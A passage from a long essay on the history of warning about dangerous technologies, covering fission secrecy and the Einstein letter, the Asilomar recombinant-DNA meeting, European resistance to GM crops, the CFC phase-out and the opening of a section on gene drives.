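From early 1940 Szilard concentrated on keeping particular results secret. He asked the Physical Review to hold back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor, and persuaded a graduate student to withhold a thesis that was already in proof. He then asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant it could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, eventually asked him to keep the result secret.

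Fermi's measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbed may have been the most valuable secret of all. German scientists later made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many. They turned to heavy water, which was extremely scarce, and never had enough. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Grace concludes more cautiously that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may have mattered little because Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

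Secrecy became general after a mistake in June 1940, when two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards plutonium, a new element that could fuel a bomb, without seeing its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, got a place on a committee of the National Research Council and wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, asking them to send him papers related to fission before publication. His committee would approve harmless papers and circulate sensitive ones to a few researchers. He promised that authors would eventually get credit, with the original date.

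Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement. An admiral had told Szilard in April that the physicists could censor themselves if they wanted to. APS News (2024) describes a paper, submitted in January 1941, on the discovery of plutonium. The Physical Review printed it in 1946, after the journal's editor gave the president of the American Physical Society a chance to stop publication.

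Breit's plan resembled the one Joliot had rejected, so changed circumstances probably mattered more than the design. France was collapsing, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, wrote that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. The plan also needed the consent of a few editors rather than every physicist who might want to publish.

### What the silence told the Soviet Union

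The disappearance of fission research from the journals was itself a clue. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (Pais, 1990) describes a letter that the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov sent to Stalin in April 1942. Flerov had noticed that recent American, British and German journals contained nothing about fission, and correctly concluded that scientists in those countries were working on it in secret. He urged Stalin to look into uranium.

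Bostrom's *Spycatcher* example shows how a ban can advertise a book, but Flerov learned from an unannounced absence of papers on fission. The absence was noticeable because fission had been such a popular subject. To avoid sending this signal, editors would have had to keep printing dull papers about it.

But Soviet scientists had other sources. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of a history by David Holloway, they learned from a 1940 New York Times article that the American and German programmes were advancing. In February 1941 Maslov proposed military uses of atomic energy in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* and pointed to research papers, most published abroad. That September a spy in London reported that Britain had decided to build a bomb. A New York Review of Books reviewer of Holloway's book considers it unclear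 whether Flerov's letter would have made any difference without the spies.

Stalin approved a project in 1942 but gave it few resources until August 1945. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the intelligence was a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money. Journals, letters and spies had not persuaded them, but the bombing of Hiroshima did. Carnegie Quarterly reports estimates that, without espionage, the first Soviet bomb would have been ready in 1951 or 1952 instead of 1949. Perfect secrecy could therefore have gained the United States two or three more years, but according to the leak formula, a project with thousands of people would almost certainly include a spy.

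### The Einstein letter

While Szilard was trying to hide fission from Germany, he was also trying to interest the American government in it. According to Badash and colleagues, his original aim in the summer of 1939 was defensive. He and the physicist Eugene Wigner wanted Belgium to keep the Congo's rich uranium ore from Germany. Albert Einstein knew the Belgian queen, so they visited him at his summer cottage and told him about the chain reaction, which he had not heard of.

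Szilard then took advice from Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, and the warning to Belgium became a letter to President Roosevelt. The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* quotes Szilard's view that Einstein, unlike most scientists, did not fear making a fool of himself. The letter, dated 2 August 1939, said that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port. It suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure uranium and help find private money for experiments.

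The letter contained no request for a bomb project, but it was difficult to read without wanting one, because the obvious protection against a possible German bomb was to build one first. Roosevelt received the letter in October and set up a committee, which promised $6,000 for materials. C. P. Snow, the editor of the British magazine Discovery, had already argued publicly along the same lines on the eve of the war. He wrote that nobody could trust people with such a weapon, but that America had to make it before Germany did. Drexler made a similar argument about molecular manufacturing 64 years later.

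The letter probably had less practical effect than its fame suggests. The committee did very little, and Grace concludes that it does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of American work. Badash and colleagues give more credit to a calculation by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham. In the spring of 1940, they worked out that a bomb would need only a few kilograms, rather than tons, of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily. Their work revived the British project and encouraged the faltering American one, which eventually cost $2 billion.

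Frisch and Peierls also wrote to warn officials about the atomic bomb, and the officials responded by building it. This is a serious problem for the view that private warnings lead to restraint. The fear of a German bomb turned out to be mistaken, since Germany had not even built a working reactor by the end of the war. By late 1944, the Manhattan Project no longer depended on that fear. Rotblat left then, when it had become clear that Germany would not have a bomb, but hardly anyone followed him.

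### The Franck Report

In June 1945 seven scientists at the University of Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the War Department a secret report on how to use the bomb. According to CERN Courier, scientists there worried mainly about the bombing of a Japanese city and how to control and inspect nuclear materials internationally.

The Franck Report argued that secrecy could not keep the United States ahead for long, because scientists in other countries already knew the basic facts. It said that only an international agreement could give lasting protection, and that a surprise attack on Japan would make other countries less likely to trust the United States enough to sign one. It recommended first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It also said that Americans might not approve of being the first to use such an indiscriminate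 weapon if they understood its effects.

This argument for a broad warning reached only officials. A panel of four senior physicists, including Fermi, advised that no demonstration seemed likely to end the war, and two months later the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The public learned that the bomb existed after it was too late to object to its first use, which was a serious loss if the public should have a fair say.

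An earlier announcement might not have prevented the arms race, though. Holloway thought Stalin probably would not have accepted international control even if the Americans had told him about the bomb before using it. Stalin objected to an American monopoly, and the simplest way to end it was to build his own bomb.

### The scientists' campaign after 1945

In the autumn of 1945 the War Department supported a bill that would have given military officers a large role in running atomic energy and set severe penalties for revealing secrets. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, most of whom had no experience of politics, went to Washington to oppose it. They briefed senators, wrote for newspapers, spoke to civic groups and formed what became the Federation of American Scientists.

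Their main argument about secrecy was that very little was left to protect. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* reports that the Federation's founders insisted there was "no secret to be kept". That autumn, William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, who also opposed scientific secrecy, set out to learn how the bomb worked and publish the details, which displeased the War Department.

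The scientists' campaign partly succeeded. The War Department's bill failed, and in August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put a civilian commission in charge of atomic energy. The scientists cannot take all the credit, because some of Truman's officials had also turned against the first bill. But senators would have found it much harder to challenge the army's expertise without physicists to advise them.

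News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke while the Senate was working on the Act, and the final version treated almost all information about nuclear weapons and materials as secret unless the commission released it. It also largely ended cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. This part of the law was crude, but legislators wrote it more because they feared losing an advantage than because of publicity about the bomb's dangers. A warning confined to physicists would not have removed that fear.

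### Recombinant DNA: from a telephone call to a moratorium

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Paul Berg's at Stanford University, described a plan to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a biologist who heard about the plan, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Warning one person was enough because Berg could make that decision himself.

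A single telephone call was no longer enough once many laboratories could do the same kind of experiment. Asimov's *The Biorisk Question* explains that the hazards had seemed distant until Mertz's work on EcoRI, an enzyme that cuts DNA, made it easy to join arbitrary pieces. In June 1973, biologists at a conference in New Hampshire heard how Herbert Boyer and his colleagues had used the enzyme to move genes between bacteria. Most voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences about the risks. They also voted, by a much narrower margin, to publish the letter, which appeared in *Science* that September.

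The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee, and in July 1974 he and ten others, including Boyer, published a second letter. They asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and inserting DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. The committee announced its request at a press conference, so the warning now reached the public as well as scientists. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. As far as anyone knows, scientists everywhere observed this voluntary moratorium.

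Berg's committee succeeded where Szilard had failed in 1939, partly because it asked for less and partly because biologists were not preparing for a war. They had to give up a few experiments for several months, but they could still take credit for work they had already done.

### The Asilomar meeting

In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether and how to end the moratorium. Admission was by invitation. Most participants were molecular biologists, and a few were lawyers. Sixteen journalists also attended, but agreed to publish nothing until the meeting was over. Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, sent an open letter arguing that the people most at risk, such as laboratory technicians and cleaners, should take part in the decisions.

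The organisers limited the discussion to accidents. One of them, David Baltimore, said at the start that the meeting would not cover biological weapons or the ethics of altering human genes. This made agreement much easier but left out deliberate misuse, which became a real danger. The Soviet Union was then setting up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. Discussing weapons at Asilomar would hardly have stopped the programme, and the safety rules that came out of the meeting could not have stopped it either.

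Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* reports Berg's observation that scientists acknowledged the risks of other people's experiments but not of their own. One participant warned that doing nothing would lead to a public backlash and legislation. The participants finally agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Riskier experiments would require better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab, and scientists would not yet do the most dangerous ones.

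Researchers soon produced such a bacterium. It needed a chemical not normally found in the human gut. The Foresight Guidelines later proposed the same idea for nanotechnology, under the name "vitamin architecture". A warning to technologists had led to a safer design within about a year, which is good evidence for the first premise of the argument for a narrow warning. But the warning was public by then, and the biologists knew that others might write the rules if they did not.

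In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that were broadly similar to the recommendations. They set four levels of laboratory containment and prohibited some experiments, including the deliberate release of recombinant organisms. The guidelines were mandatory for scientists with NIH funding but voluntary for companies. Boyer had co-founded Genentech that April, hoping to make medicines with the new methods, so some technologists now had a large financial interest in how strict the rules were. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco who were racing to copy the gene for insulin used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet approved, and later destroyed the results.

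### The Cambridge moratorium

On the day the NIH published its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on a laboratory that Harvard University planned for moderately risky experiments. The alarm had begun inside the university, where some biologists opposed the laboratory. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who was hostile to Harvard, took up their case. The following year he asked the National Academy of Sciences to investigate newspaper reports of strange creatures in New England.

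Cambridge was a likely place for a broad warning to lead to bad rules, if such warnings usually do. In July 1976 its council imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and later extended it. The council also appointed a review board of eight residents, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA. They included a nurse, a doctor, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business.

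The board spent months questioning scientists on both sides, and in January 1977 it unanimously recommended allowing the research. It wanted the NIH guidelines to be binding in the city, with extra precautions such as better training and a local safety committee. It also stated that the search for knowledge did not justify exposing people to a risk unless informed citizens were willing to accept it. The council made most of the board's recommendations law in February.

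So residents with no special training reached nearly the same conclusion as the experts, after a delay of about seven months. The law didn't drive the research away, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Cambridge is only one university town, with an unusual number of scientists to consult, so other places might have reacted differently. But the case weakens the claim that the public can't judge an unfamiliar risk, and it suggests that giving people time and a specific question may matter more than whether they are alarmed at first.

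### Why Congress passed no law

Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978. The best known, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have created a national commission to regulate the research. Universities and scientific societies lobbied hard against strict controls, and none of the bills became law.

New evidence helped the scientists. Specialists in infectious disease concluded in 1977 that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. In 1979 an NIH team reported that a mouse tumour virus was far less infectious when bacteria carried its DNA than when it was on its own. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most ordinary experiments were exempt or required only simple precautions. The NIH also added more people from outside science to the committee that advised on the guidelines.

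Guidelines were easier to relax than a law would have been. If Congress had passed a strict law in 1977, scientists might have spent years persuading it to repeal the law, even though the danger had turned out to be mostly imaginary. This is the best evidence here for worrying about controlling a technology too early. But the Cambridge rules were a law, and the research still grew. A law can also require its own review after a few years.

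### Two readings of Asilomar

Most scientists consider the meeting a success. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* repeats the common view that the meeting set a standard for how scientists should debate risk. In this view, biologists acted before anyone was hurt, earned public trust and avoided a crude law.

Critics reply that a small group made a decision that belonged to everyone. Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, making public policy in private. The scientists' choice of agenda supports him, because although biologists were qualified to estimate whether a bacterium would survive in a drain, people outside the field had just as much interest in whether anyone should alter human genes.

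Grace's second case study partly supports both sides. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015) on Asilomar, she concluded that the meeting plausibly averted regulation and improved scientists' relations with the public. It also appears to have improved general laboratory safety. She did not try to answer whether such research was better off without regulation, which partly determines whether the meeting was good for society. The dangers that prompted the meeting were effectively nonexistent, and experts disagree about whether the scientists should have known this.

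Asilomar is a weak test of self-regulation because the engineered bacteria turned out to be harmless. If they had been dangerous, loosening the rules after a few years might have led to disaster, and people would now cite the meeting as an example of experts protecting their own work. The organisers still deserve credit for stopping to check, since they could not have known the bacteria were harmless.

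In February 2025, Rice University, Stanford and the Science History Institute marked the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar meeting with a conference called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, by one of the organisers of its discussions, criticises the assumption that took hold after 1975 that an organism is safe if it is physically contained. This assumption makes no sense for organisms that people intend to release, such as genetically modified crops. The conference also covered biological weapons, which the 1975 meeting had left out. The original agenda had therefore shaped which dangers biologists were prepared for.

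### Who could act, and what the public did

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases that seemed similar to the development of artificial intelligence, including these two. Self-governance seemed more likely when the risk was salient, the field was small, and journals and respected scientists supported it. The threat of government action also seemed to help. In April 1939 the physicists' field was small and they had some support from journals, but Szilard had little standing and a bomb seemed remote. The biologists had nearly all these advantages by 1975.

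The physicists also faced a much harder problem than the biologists. Biologists could remove the risk of an experiment by stopping it, but physicists who stopped their work could only hope that German physicists would stop too. Restraint by technologists is therefore much better evidence for warning them first when the danger is an accident than when it is a weapon that a rival wants.

Neither warning stayed entirely among technologists for long. Biologists published theirs about two years after Pollack's telephone call. Physicists told officials within months of discovering fission. They kept a set of measurements and designs secret until 1945, but they did not manage to hide the danger. Keeping technical details secret is more practical than keeping a risk secret, and scientists can do the first without the second. For example, they can tell the public that a bomb is possible without saying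 how well carbon absorbs neutrons.

In 1939 newspapers told readers that an atomic bomb might destroy New York, and the public did almost nothing. There was no panic and no premature law. Badash and colleagues note that even the scientists thought little about the moral questions, because they expected any weapon to be a long way off. People became involved in 1945, when Congress had to decide who would control the bomb, and in Cambridge in 1976, when Harvard wanted to open a laboratory for recombinant DNA research. In both cases they had a particular decision to influence, and experts on more than one side to explain it.

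## Genetically modified crops and CFCs: the rules that followed public alarm

Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, heard about recombinant DNA before Harvard opened its laboratory, and within months they agreed to the research. Most Europeans heard about genetically modified crops when ships were already carrying the first harvests to them, and their governments later stopped approving new ones for about five years. Public alarm also led governments to restrict chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Many plant scientists still think the halt on crops was a mistake, and people who would rather warn only technologists can cite it as evidence. But they also have to account for the CFC restrictions, which hardly anyone now wants to reverse.

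### How modified crops reached Europe

The first modified crops that farmers grew on a large scale included soybeans that survive a common weedkiller and maize that makes its own insecticide. European officials had prepared for such crops with a 1990 law that required approval for each release. Few people outside government, industry and campaign groups had followed the law's passage.

There were a few early attempts to consult the public. In November 1994, 16 ordinary people questioned experts at a conference in London on plant biotechnology. They gave the technology qualified support and wanted modified foods labelled. In February 1996, two British supermarket chains began selling purée made from modified tomatoes. The tins were clearly labelled, cost less than the alternative, and sold well.

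The European Union approved imports of Monsanto's genetically modified soybeans in April 1996, and American exporters mixed them with ordinary soybeans. Soy goes into a large share of processed food, so shoppers couldn't tell which products contained the modified beans or easily avoid them.

The timing was bad. In March 1996 the British government had announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease by eating beef from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Officials had spent years saying beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister had offered his young daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras. BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification, but it gave Europeans a good reason to doubt official assurances about invisible dangers in food.

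In August 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that modified potatoes had harmed rats. Reviewers for the Royal Society later judged his experiments flawed, but newspapers were already campaigning against "Frankenstein food" by early 1999. That May, American scientists reported that pollen from insect-resistant maize could kill monarch caterpillars in the laboratory. Later field studies found the danger negligible. This looks much like an availability cascade, although it began among people whom officials had recently misled.

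### The halt on approvals

In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing modified products. Approvals stopped without a new law because officials did not finish the procedures that existing law required. According to USTR, the American government's trade office, Austria, Luxembourg, France, Italy, Greece and Germany also banned particular crops that the EU had already approved.

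The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. WTO (2006) reported that its panel had found a general halt in practice from June 1999 to August 2003, even though the European side "categorically denied" that one existed. The panel also found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products in the complaint, and that none of the national bans was based on a proper risk assessment.

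The panel's main findings were about procedure. It did not rule on the general safety of modified organisms or on whether the European approval law was legal, according to *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, an analysis published by the American Society of International Law. The findings had little practical effect because the EU had already resumed approvals, starting with a sweet maize in 2004.

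The panel had strict confidentiality rules but could not keep its conclusions among a few governments for eight months. According to ASIL, two campaign groups put its confidential interim report on their websites, and the panel called this "surprising and disturbing". One group replied that it had acted in the public interest.

The halt was a crude control because it delayed crops regardless of what each one did. It is harder to call it premature, since American farmers had been growing modified crops for several years by 1999, and European scientific committees had assessed some of the crops that countries banned. In 2016 the American National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones.

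The halt also produced some of what the public had asked for. In 2003 the EU adopted rules for labelling and tracing modified food, and since 2015 member states have been able to ban cultivation on their territory without showing that a crop is dangerous. Almost the only modified crop grown in Europe is one type of maize, mostly in Spain, although European farm animals eat large amounts of imported modified soy. Someone who cares mainly about the public having a fair say could therefore see the outcome as a partial success, but it is hard to explain why well-aimed rules would accept a crop in animal feed and not in local fields.

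### What the delay cost

The most famous estimate concerns Golden Rice, a variety whose grain contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Ordinary rice plants also make beta-carotene, but not in the grain. According to World Health Organization figures in TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*, vitamin A deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year, and half of them die within 12 months of losing their sight.

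In 2014 the agricultural economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over roughly a decade because of the delay in approving Golden Rice. Their model treats approval as a decision that a government can postpone but cannot reverse, so waiting for more information has some value. They calculated that the Indian government must have put the costs of the rice at $199 million a year or more for waiting to seem worthwhile. This figure measures the strength of the opposition, not any harm the rice would have done.

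The estimate of lost life depends heavily on when the rice was ready. *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems*, an opinion article in Scientific American, used the estimate and assumed that only regulatory approval had delayed the rice. But the version announced in 2000 contained very little beta-carotene. In 2005, researchers reported a version with up to 23 times as much, and breeders then struggled to match the yields of local varieties. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that these difficulties, not activists, explained most of the delay. If farmers could not have had a useful variety until five years after the model's starting date, the estimate would fall by about half.

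The approval dates give this objection some support. The earliest safety assessment that PhilRice, the Philippine government's rice institute, mentions is from February 2018. But regulation can also slow research. Each field trial needed permission, and activists attacked at least one test field in the Philippines. Bjørn Lomborg reported in Project Syndicate that Greenpeace had called the rice a failure after almost 20 years of development. Ingo Potrykus, one of the rice's inventors, blamed the failure almost entirely on opposition to modified food. Greenpeace can't fairly count a delay as evidence against the rice if Greenpeace helped cause it.

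In *Golden Rice no progress to be seen do we still need it*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) answered their critics and kept their main conclusion that misguided regulations had caused the loss of millions of healthy life years and billions of dollars. In the early years, when there was no good variety to plant, the losses were probably well below their estimate, but they have continued to rise.

In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for planting. Its Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024 after 14 opponents, including Greenpeace, brought a case. The judges cited conflicting scientific views and demanded proof of safety. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported that the ruling was still in effect in December 2025 while the Supreme Court reviewed it.

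The court had objected to a lack of "full scientific certainty", a standard no food could meet. Yet Philippine farmers were growing modified maize on 741,000 hectares at the time. By June 2026 regulators had approved another modified rice, enriched with iron and zinc, as Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* reported. MASIPAG, a network of farmers, scientists and campaigners, objected that malnutrition comes from poverty and needs social remedies. This is a reasonable argument for doing more about poverty, but hungry families could presumably benefit from both social remedies and enriched rice.

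European alarm may have helped delay modified crops elsewhere. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, the United States told the WTO panel that the European halt had encouraged some developing countries to restrict the crops and hinder research. The European side said it was defending its right to assess risks carefully. The United States had an interest in blaming Europe, but its claim is plausible for countries that hoped to sell food to Europe.

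Estimates for other crops are very uncertain. In 2017, Wesseler, Zilberman and two colleagues calculated that a one-year delay in approving an insect-resistant cowpea in Nigeria would lead to between 100 and 3,000 deaths. In 2022, another group estimated that if the EU grew modified crops as widely as the United States does, greenhouse gas emissions would fall by about 33 million tonnes a year. Most of that reduction depends on the assumption that higher European yields would let farmers elsewhere clear less land.

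### Gene editing under the older law

The EU replaced its 1990 law in 2001, before breeders had gene-editing tools, which change DNA at a chosen place. The 2001 law exempted older methods in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and look for useful mutations. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption did not cover newer methods of causing mutations. A breeder could therefore make thousands of random changes without the approval required for modified organisms, but needed that approval for one deliberate change. The Locomotive Act similarly subjected light motor cars to rules written before they existed.

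Officials then took eight years to change the rules. The European Commission concluded in a 2021 study that the old law did not suit many gene-edited plants. It proposed a replacement in July 2023. Governments and Parliament reached a provisional deal in December 2025, and Parliament adopted it on 17 June 2026. The vote was 431 to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026).

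The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) creates two categories. Category 1 covers plants whose changes could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding, within limits on the size and number of changes. Once officials verify this, the EU treats the plant like any other. Category 2 covers edited plants with more complex changes, which still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labels. The older law still applies to plants that carry genes from species they could not breed with.

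This rule is better targeted because it depends mostly on what has changed in the plant, but it still treats some equal risks differently. The Regulation keeps every edited plant that tolerates weedkillers in the stricter category, because careless use of such plants can produce resistant weeds. This danger exists "regardless of the breeding technique", as the Regulation states, but the stricter rules don't apply to a conventionally bred plant with the same tolerance.

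Breeders will not benefit for some time. The *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* says that the Regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028, ten years after the court's ruling. As of October 2026 the Commission was still preparing the detailed rules and had just finished collecting evidence from the public. Organic farmers' groups remain opposed, mainly because they fear that patents will give a few companies control over seeds, a concern that more evidence that the plants are safe to eat will not address.

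### CFCs from a scientific paper to a treaty

CFCs were originally a safety improvement. Chemists introduced them around 1930 to replace poisonous and flammable refrigerants, and the gases were so stable that they seemed harmless. In late 1973 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, realised that this stability was the problem. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each atom can then destroy ozone in two steps:

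Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so it can repeat the process tens of thousands of times. Losing ozone matters because ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

Molina and Rowland checked their reasoning with a specialist at Berkeley and published it in *Nature* in June 1974. Few journalists noticed. In September the two chemists held a press conference at a meeting of the American Chemical Society and called for an end to CFCs in spray cans. Their public warning came about nine months after their discovery and more than a decade before anyone could prove that the gases had damaged the ozone layer.

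The response was quick. In November 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council asked the American government to ban CFC sprays. Newspapers and a television comedy took up the subject. Sunstein wrote in 2007 that American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. A large manufacturer of household products stopped using CFCs in 1975, and Oregon passed a ban the same year. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar rules.

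These first rules covered CFCs in spray cans, which shoppers could see and replace, but not in refrigerators, foams or industrial solvents. World CFC production began to rise again in the early 1980s. The European Community, which had large producers to protect, limited production capacity and cut CFC use in sprays by only 30%.

Scientific opinion became less alarming too. Between 1979 and 1984 the American National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual loss of ozone from about 16% to between 2% and 4%. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they were dangerous. It had also been working on substitutes, but stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. DuPont's chemists knew about the danger as well as anyone, but the company no longer had a reason to keep paying for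 the work.

In May 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third, which no model had predicted. DuPont announced in 1986 that it would support international limits on CFCs. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet shown that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole, so the treaty was partly a precaution.

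Negotiators designed the Montreal Protocol so that later meetings could tighten the schedule without writing a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs entirely and created a fund to help poorer countries comply. Two years later they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. The protocol was close to the kind of correctable decision that Collingridge recommended, though negotiators mostly corrected it by making it stricter.

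According to the United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries keep to the treaty. But many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, so in 2016 governments agreed to reduce these as well.

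### Why one set of rules was better aimed

The most important difference between the two cases is that CFCs were dangerous. A rule restricting a harmless product will look misguided however carefully legislators write it. But legislators in 1978 could not be sure CFCs were dangerous, so they had to base their decisions on other things.

With CFCs, scientists could say exactly what harm to look for. Molina and Rowland had described a chemical reaction, and researchers could test each step and measure chlorine and ozone in the stratosphere. Opponents of modified crops worried about long-term effects that they often could not specify, so it was difficult to say what evidence would be enough to end the halt. Governments can also check the air for signs that somebody is breaking the CFC rules. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others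 later traced much of the increase to eastern China. By contrast, according to the European Regulation on gene-edited plants, no laboratory can distinguish identical DNA sequences by how they came about.

Cheap substitutes make a ban easy to accept whether or not it is a good idea, so they explain less about these two cases than they first seem to. Roll-on deodorants and other propellants were cheap alternatives to CFC sprays, and new refrigerants later made a complete phase-out possible. European shoppers also had an excellent substitute for modified soybeans in ordinary soybeans. But the people who might have gained most from modified crops, such as children with vitamin A deficiency, were not European shoppers.

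Trust mattered in both cases. Rowland and Molina were university scientists with no product to sell, and the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the main points of their argument about CFCs in 1976. By 1986, international teams of scientists had given negotiators a common set of facts. European regulators asked the public to trust them about genetically modified food just after the BSE crisis, and the companies offering reassurance were selling the seeds.

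### Public awareness or late disclosure?

The most relevant difference for deciding whom to warn is how soon the public heard after the experts did. With CFCs, the public heard soon afterward and could follow the argument as the evidence came in. With genetically modified crops, companies and officials had discussed the technology for years before most shoppers heard that it was already in their food.

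In a European study published in 2001, researchers led by Claire Marris and Brian Wynne asked people about genetically modified crops in 55 discussion groups across five countries. Participants rarely demanded zero risk. They wanted to know who had decided that the crops were needed, who would benefit, and why nobody had told them before the products went on sale. Many mentioned BSE as an example of how officials behave. This suggests that much of the anger was about how the crops were introduced, although people who already dislike a product may find such complaints easier to express than a vague unease about eating it.

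Late disclosure cannot fully explain the backlash. Americans, who had not recently lived through BSE, ate the same unlabelled soybeans and had heard little more about them, but their government approved new crops without a comparable dispute. The tomato purée was labelled, but supermarkets still withdrew it in 1999 when customers turned against modified food. Secrecy seems to have been most damaging when people already had a reason to distrust whoever kept quiet, and once they were angry, honest labels came too late to reassure them. Labels may work better when people are calmer. In Vermont, opposition to modified food fell after the state required labels.

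An opponent of broad warnings could reply that an earlier debate would only have brought the halt sooner. The London panel of 1994 suggests otherwise, but its 16 volunteers had several days to question experts, while most of the public would have followed the debate through headlines. The crop case clearly does not show that an early public warning led to a bad rule, because there was no early warning that most Europeans would have noticed. Experts and companies knew first, as they would under a narrow warning, and the public found out by accident.

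The new European rules may provide a better test. From 2028, bags of category 1 seed will carry a label and the plants will be listed in a public database, but food made from them will need no special label. Shoppers will again be unable to tell which food is altered, this time after years of open debate. If they accept the food, that would be some evidence that shoppers in 1996 objected more to the surprise than to the technology.

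## Gene drives, mirror bacteria and outdoor climate experiments

European shoppers learned about modified soybeans late, largely because nobody had set out to tell them. In three more recent fields, researchers chose whom to tell and when. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, who was involved in two of them, publicly announced the dangers of gene drives before he had built one in an animal, but he discussed mirror bacteria in private for almost three years. In the third, a team that wanted to test whether sea salt could brighten clouds told its host city very little in advance.

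### Gene drives: publishing before building

An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that reaches nearly all of them, so it can spread through a wild population even if it doesn't benefit the animals. Austin Burt, a British geneticist, proposed a way to engineer one in 2003. *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* (Esvelt et al., 2014) explains that the drive cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell copies the drive into the gap when it repairs the break.

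A gene drive could spread quickly. If copying never fails and the drive does no harm to its carriers, an animal passes on the ordinary gene only if it inherited that gene from both parents, so the ordinary gene's share of the population is squared in every generation. If it starts at 99%, it falls to about 0.6% after nine generations, which can take less than a year for a tropical mosquito. Real drives would spread more slowly, because copying sometimes fails and wild animals do not mix evenly. But a few escaped animals might still change a whole species, and a country that released a drive would be deciding for neighbouring countries as well.

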